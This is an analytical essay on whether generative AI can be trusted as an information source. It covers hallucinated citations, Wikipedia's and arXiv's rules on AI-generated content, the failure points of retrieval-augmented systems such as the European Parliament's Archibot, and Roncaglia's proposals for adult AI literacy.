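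If the chatbot gets the year wrong, the user can point out the mistake, and the chatbot may then give the right year. This does not change the model's weights, so the next person who asks may get the same wrong answer. Only the developer can change the model, and it contains no stored sentence about Wikipedia that the developer could edit.

Few people use Wikipedia's tools for checking claims. Roncaglia notes that occasional users rarely open the talk page and often do not know it exists. They still benefit from other people's checking, because one careful reader in a thousand may be enough to correct an article for everyone else, whereas someone who checks a chatbot's answer usually helps only themselves.

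### Checked texts as training material

Developers train models on a great deal of text that editors and reviewers have checked. Turbanti mentions that several training corpora include Wikipedia, so its biases can pass directly into the models.

On 24 February 2025 Roncaglia discussed this dependence at a hearing of the Culture Committee of Italy's Chamber of Deputies. In his slides, *Digitale e cultura* (2025), he says a generative system can learn to use language without high-quality text, but has an enormous need for such text if its answers are to be correct, useful, complete, representative and well anchored in sources.

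He therefore urged the deputies to digitise the research that Italian scholars have produced over the years, which digitisation plans too often neglect, as well as primary sources such as old books and archival documents, which remain essential. He also wanted universities to preserve and digitise their teaching materials. He called adequate representation of Italian culture in training corpora a geopolitical as well as a cultural priority.

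His written evidence, *Ecosistema digitale*, adds that a good corpus costs far more to build than one collected indiscriminately from the web. He asks whether it would be desirable and possible to create an authoritative, certified "cultural corpus", which developers could use only after giving explicit guarantees. He also asks whether everyone should have access to a country's cultural heritage for training, and who should supervise that access. He leaves these questions open. He thinks most of the work on them remains to be done and will need European coordination, and that the European Union's AI Act of 2024 barely touches on them.

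Better training texts would probably make answers more accurate, but it is less clear how they could link those answers to sources. A model trained only on certified texts would still have no record of which text supported a given statement, and it could still hallucinate. A certified corpus would help more with sourcing if the system could search it while answering.

Someone would also have to certify the corpus. Nature and Britannica are both authoritative, but they could not agree on what counted as an error in an article about lipids. Wikipedia avoids this problem by never declaring an entry finished, which a certified corpus could not do.

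### Generated text in encyclopedias and scholarship

Some of the text that people check is itself AI-generated. Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia contributors, says in its report on 2025, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, that its staff found more and more text with signs of AI writing, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. They did not consider every use of AI a problem, but they spot-checked new editors' citations to confirm that the sources existed.

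The English-language Wikipedia has since tightened its rules. Under a guideline of 24 November 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, editors were not supposed to use language models to write new articles from scratch. Many editors saw this guideline as a placeholder, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). On 20 March 2026 they voted 40 to 2 for a stricter version that prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) lists two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own, and they may use one to translate whole articles.

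The guideline's stated reason is that generated text often violates Wikipedia's core policies. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, summarises these policies as requiring objective writing and verifiable third-party sources, and ruling out original research. A model without retrieval does not start from sources, so an editor who adds footnotes afterwards has to look for support for statements already written.

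The rule covers only the English edition. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that the German edition had already voted by a majority of almost two-thirds for a comprehensive ban. This fits Roncaglia's description of Wikipedia in 2021 as a constellation of slightly different and evolving policies.

Editors' workload may matter more than the wording of the rules. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that more and more administrative reports concerned language models and that editors "were being overwhelmed". Roncaglia's explanation of Wikipedia's reliability assumes that there are enough people to check what others write. A language model can produce a plausible paragraph with references in seconds, but an editor still has to look up each reference.

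Scholarly publishers have the same difficulty. In April 2025 Springer Nature published *Mastering Machine Learning*, a $169 introductory e-book by Govindakumar Madhavan. After a tip from a reader, Retraction Watch, a site that follows retractions and misconduct, checked 18 of the book's 46 citations. In June it reported that two-thirds of those 18 either did not exist or contained substantial errors. Three of the researchers cited confirmed that works under their names were fake or that the citations were badly wrong. Even if the other 28 citations were all sound, about a quarter of the total would be faulty. Università Ca' Foscari Venezia's *Intelligenza Artificiale e biblioteche* (2026), a set of slides by librarians, reproduces part of the investigation.

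Madhavan did not say whether he had used a language model, so the cause is uncertain, although the citations closely resemble those that models invent. Springer Nature told Retraction Watch that authors must declare any use of AI beyond basic copy editing, and the book contained no such declaration. The Venetian librarians comment that reviewers should now check first whether the cited sources exist. Invented references are more dangerous in a published book than in a chat window, because a later author can cite the book as evidence that the works exist.

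Preprint servers, which host papers before peer review, have even less protection. In November 2025, SocArXiv, which serves the social sciences, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that the pause was meant to relieve the moderators and allow time to write a policy.

Cole (2026) reported for 404 Media in May that arXiv, which is best known for physics, mathematics and computer science, would ban researchers for a year if they submitted "AI slop", or careless machine-generated work. A critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) doubted that the staff could apply the rule on a large scale, and pointed out that arXiv exists to share papers quickly and freely rather than to check their quality.

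## Whether linked sources and informed users make the answers reliable

In *Intelligenze artificiali generative e mediazione informativa*, Roncaglia asks what readers would think of a librarian who recommended articles that did not exist. In 2023 he judged ChatGPT, Google's Bard and similar systems unsuited to reference work, in which librarians help people find sources, as long as hallucinations remained frequent. He saw no reason in principle why a machine could never do the job. He suggested that people who object that generative AI lacks human creativity may overestimate how much creativity information mediation and many kinds of academic research require.

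Two years later he was much more favourable. Roncaglia (2025), in *Verso il reference generativo?* ("Towards Generative Reference?"), writes that language models were at first prone to "bibliographic hallucinations" but can improve with better prompts, a specific assigned role, connections to traditional search tools, and reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. He tries several models on a practical example and concludes that they can recommend works accurately if someone chooses, configures and uses them with expertise. He still does not think AI can replace everything a librarian does, but he now considers it a valuable support for reference services.

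A worked example can show that accurate recommendations are possible, but not how often an ordinary user would get them. The condition about expertise also matters a great deal, because a librarian who knows how to check a bibliography is among the people least likely to be fooled by a bad one.

Roncaglia (2024), in *IA generativa, system prompt e biblioteche*, discusses system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives along with the user's question and that most users never see. He is particularly interested in prompts that assign a role, and gives an example for the San Giorgio library in Pistoia. The model predicts its answer from text that includes these instructions, so a model told to act as a reference librarian is more likely to write like one. But assigning a role doesn't give the model access to the library's catalogue. Without that access, a model told to recommend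 only books the library owns can only guess which those are. Of the methods Roncaglia lists in 2025, only the connection to search tools can supply provenance.

### Where retrieval can fail

Retrieval-augmented generation connects a language model to external sources. In 2023 Roncaglia valued it partly because a model's own information ends when its developers finish collecting the training corpus. GPT-3, for example, had no information from after 2021. Even with verified sources, any of the several steps in the process can go wrong.

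Suppose someone asks a parliamentary archive's AI system who the first president of the European Parliament was. The system has to turn this ambiguous question into a search. The answer could be Paul-Henri Spaak, who became the first president of the Common Assembly of the European Coal and Steel Community in 1952; Robert Schuman, the first president of the assembly that replaced it in 1958; or Simone Veil, the first president of the directly elected Parliament in 1979. Unless the system asks which one the user means, as a librarian probably would, it in effect chooses for them.

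At the search stage, matching keywords finds documents that contain the reader's words but misses those that put the same thing differently. Comparing embeddings finds passages similar in meaning to the question, which may include a speech about the president of some other body. Neither method can find a document that nobody has digitised, and both may miss one in which the scanning software misread Spaak's name.

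The search may return hundreds of passages, but the system usually gives the model only the few that it ranks highest. The model writes its answer from the question and those passages, so a decisive passage ranked just below them has no effect on the answer. The model still predicts one token at a time, so it can merge two passages, leave out a qualification, or add a detail from its weights that appears in none of the documents.

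Finally, the system cites its sources. If the software takes each link from its own index, the linked document exists, unlike the invented essay by Leonardo on electricity, but it may not support the sentence next to the link. If the model writes the reference as part of the answer, the document may not exist.

Small failure rates add up. If search, selection and generation each succeeded 95% of the time (an invented figure) and failed independently, all three would succeed with probability $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$, so about one answer in seven would involve at least one failure. Real steps are unlikely to be independent, since a badly scanned document causes trouble for both search and selection. The share of answers free of failures would be 95% if the failures always coincided and 85% if they never did. Not every failure produces a false answer, because the model may still give the right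 answer or reply that it found nothing.

A reader who opens the linked document can catch only some of these failures. A detail the model invented will not be on the page, but a poor search is much harder to notice. If the answer names Schuman and links to a genuine record of his election in 1958, the reader has no reason to suspect that there is also a record from 1952.

### The European Parliament's archives

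The European Parliament has put a system of this kind online, called Ask the Archives. On their website, the Parliament's Archives describe it as their first generative AI tool, which lets people "chat directly" with documents. It is part of a dashboard covering over 2 million documents from 1952 to 1984 and over 580,000 parliamentary questions. Euronews (2024) reported at the launch that the tool, also known as Archibot, runs on Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. This arrangement is close to the division of labour between architect and oracle that Roncaglia recommends.

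Delepine (2025), who heads the archives unit, explains that Archibot combines a keyword search with a search by similarity of meaning and then re-ranks the results. He writes that this ensures precise results, which is a stronger claim than the design supports. One search can find what the other misses, and re-ranking gives the best passages a better chance of reaching the model, but neither step checks what the model then writes.

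C2DH's *Revolutionizing Historical Research*, the University of Luxembourg's notice of a talk by Delepine and his colleague Marco Amabilino, mentions two more components. Character recognition turns scanned pages into searchable text, and named entity extraction picks out names, such as those of people and organisations. The notice gives the period covered as 1952 to 1994, ten years longer than the period given on the Parliament's website. A reader asking about the fall of the Berlin Wall, for example, needs to know where the collection ends to tell whether a thin answer is due to a lack of debate or a lack of documents.

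According to Euronews, the archives were previously available only in French, and the tool opened them to speakers of other European languages. Roncaglia counts this kind of access among the enormous benefits of generative AI, and he told Imminent that he now often reads Chinese and Russian material in translation. But translation makes checking harder. A Polish speaker who cannot read French will struggle to check an answer against a linked French document. They can ask for a translation of the document, but then they are using one machine's output to check another's.

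Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* reports an 80% reduction in the time people spend searching and analysing documents. This is a supplier's figure for its own product, and it measures speed rather than accuracy, so it could include time saved by answers that name the wrong president.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaigning organisation, was much more critical in April 2025. Its *How not to deploy generative AI* describes a test of thirty questions in French, and reports that the system fails on simple questions and that it gave the wrong name for the Parliament's first president. Confusion between the successive assemblies might explain that mistake, but a failure at a later step could also have caused it.

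One wrong name is not enough to estimate an error rate, and thirty questions are too few to show that a public system is reliable. A system that gets 9% of questions wrong would have about a 6% chance of answering all thirty correctly. A test in French is also weak evidence about answers in other languages.

ICCL's stronger point is that people are likely to believe what they read on the Parliament's own website, so an answer there needs more testing than the same answer from a general chatbot. ICCL says that the Parliament opened a system designed for business use to the public without assessing it further, and that it did no risk assessment. Roncaglia writes that in some contexts it makes no sense to rely on AI, at least without adequate testing and clear policies on its use. If ICCL is right, the Parliament skipped at least some of that testing.

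Assistants at other institutions probably share these weaknesses. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history* mentions one at the National Library of Luxembourg, and others that the US National Archives and an archive in Lisbon are planning or piloting. Their basic design is much the same as that of the Parliament's assistant.

Libraries can also use language models before readers are involved. In *LLM e Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) per le biblioteche*, Verna, Testa and La Gorga report on a trial at the University of Turin's Arturo Graf library. They wanted to see how far such tools could help to organise, summarise and transcribe the mixed materials in the Emanuele Artom papers, and to build a body of knowledge that people could query. This is a safer first use because a librarian can compare a transcription with the original page before anyone relies on it.

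General chatbots search the whole web, where no archivist has selected the documents. The librarians at Università Ca' Foscari Venezia distinguish these chatbots from AI built into library platforms. Their slides from March 2026 include an example in which Perplexity, a web-searching chatbot whose main selling point is its linked citations, supplied an article that does not exist. This is only one case, but it is exactly what Roncaglia's imaginary librarian did.

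### "Amateur" use

Most people who ask a chatbot for sources lack the expertise that Roncaglia's 2025 judgement assumes. In *Ecosistema digitale*, he worries about "amateur" and unaware use of generative AI, partly because people may accept biased or hallucinated answers. He considers it in many ways even more important that they understand where it makes sense to rely on AI. He also mentions the control of these systems, their alignment with ethical values, and the need for suitable regulation.

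Roncaglia's example of what people get wrong is the widespread belief that a generative system looks up its answers in a sort of database, the training corpus, and more or less copies them out. He objects that this mistake keeps people from seeing what is new about these systems and how they could use them. It probably affects trust as well, although he does not say so explicitly. Someone who takes an answer for a copy will assume that somebody wrote the original and perhaps checked it.

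Retrieval makes this misunderstanding harder to correct, because a chatbot with a search tool does look things up, so a user who imagines a database is now partly right. The user needs to know which parts of an answer come from a document and which from the model, but the wording gives few clues.

Roncaglia describes things that people do not know and could learn, but his remarks do not amount to a theory of misplaced trust. He does not claim that fluent answers lead even well-informed readers to stop checking. If fluent answers do have this effect, education will help less than he hopes.

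### AI literacy

Roncaglia's remedy is AI literacy, which he calls perhaps the most important part of information literacy today. Much of it consists of skills older than AI. Roncaglia explains that to judge a source, people need traditional skills, such as recognising its provenance, authority, coherence and completeness, and digital ones, such as searching the web, telling different types of content apart, and finding and interpreting metadata. A reader with these skills who got the answer "Schuman" would open the link, see that the document dates from 1958, and perhaps wonder whether the Parliament had existed in some form before then. The last step depends on knowing a little history, which a course on chatbots would not teach.

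These skills only help when people use them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 14 answers in 100 contain an error, and that readers check one answer in ten and catch every error there. They will miss about 13 of the 14 faulty answers. If they check half of the answers, they will still miss seven. But checking is well worth the trouble for a single important question.

Roncaglia agrees that schools and universities should teach these skills first, but he thinks policymakers neglect adults who consider their education finished. People of fifty, many of them in responsible jobs, went to school before schools discussed climate change, let alone generative AI. He told Imminent that everyone should perhaps spend a month a year learning. In *Ecosistema digitale* he also considers one day a week, and says that attendance should be voluntary but come with incentives.

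Roncaglia suggests that Italy could keep school staff it would otherwise lose and have them teach adults. He cites forecasts that the country will have almost a million and a half fewer people of school age in ten years' time, and that the number of school staff will fall by about 60,000 over the decade to 2030. AI may also reduce how much people need to work, which would give adults time to study if employers shortened working hours instead of cutting jobs. It is a lot to assume that employers would do this, or that a government would keep paying for posts it had planned to lose. Roncaglia admits that the proposal needs much more study than he could give it there.

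The content of such courses would also become outdated quickly. DigComp 2.2, the European Union's framework for digital skills, came out in 2022 with new material on AI, and by early 2025 Roncaglia thought it had aged badly, especially on that subject. Lessons about a particular chatbot's typical mistakes would age even faster, as the Florence example did within months. It would be better to teach the difference between retrieving a document and generating a text, which has lasted longer.

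AI Leap, a national programme in Estonia, gives schools free AI tools and trains people to use them, according to an account by Marion Jõepera that Imminent published with the Roncaglia interview. In January 2026 it began to distribute a learning app to students in the tenth and eleventh grades, reaching about 20,000 of them and 3,000 teachers. Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students were already using AI to get through their schoolwork faster. The programme trains teachers first, as Roncaglia also recommends. The figures don't show whether participants have become better at spotting false answers.

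Librarians need to learn too. A contributor to AIB (2023), the abstracts of the Italian Library Association's congress, warns them against both technophobia and "technomania" (adopting a technology because it is fashionable). The contributor advises them to monitor how AI performs in each kind of library work, including automated reference.

Roncaglia names information mediation in archives, libraries and museums among the jobs at risk from generative AI. A library that replaced its reference librarians with generative AI would lose the expertise on which the favourable judgement he made in 2025 depends.
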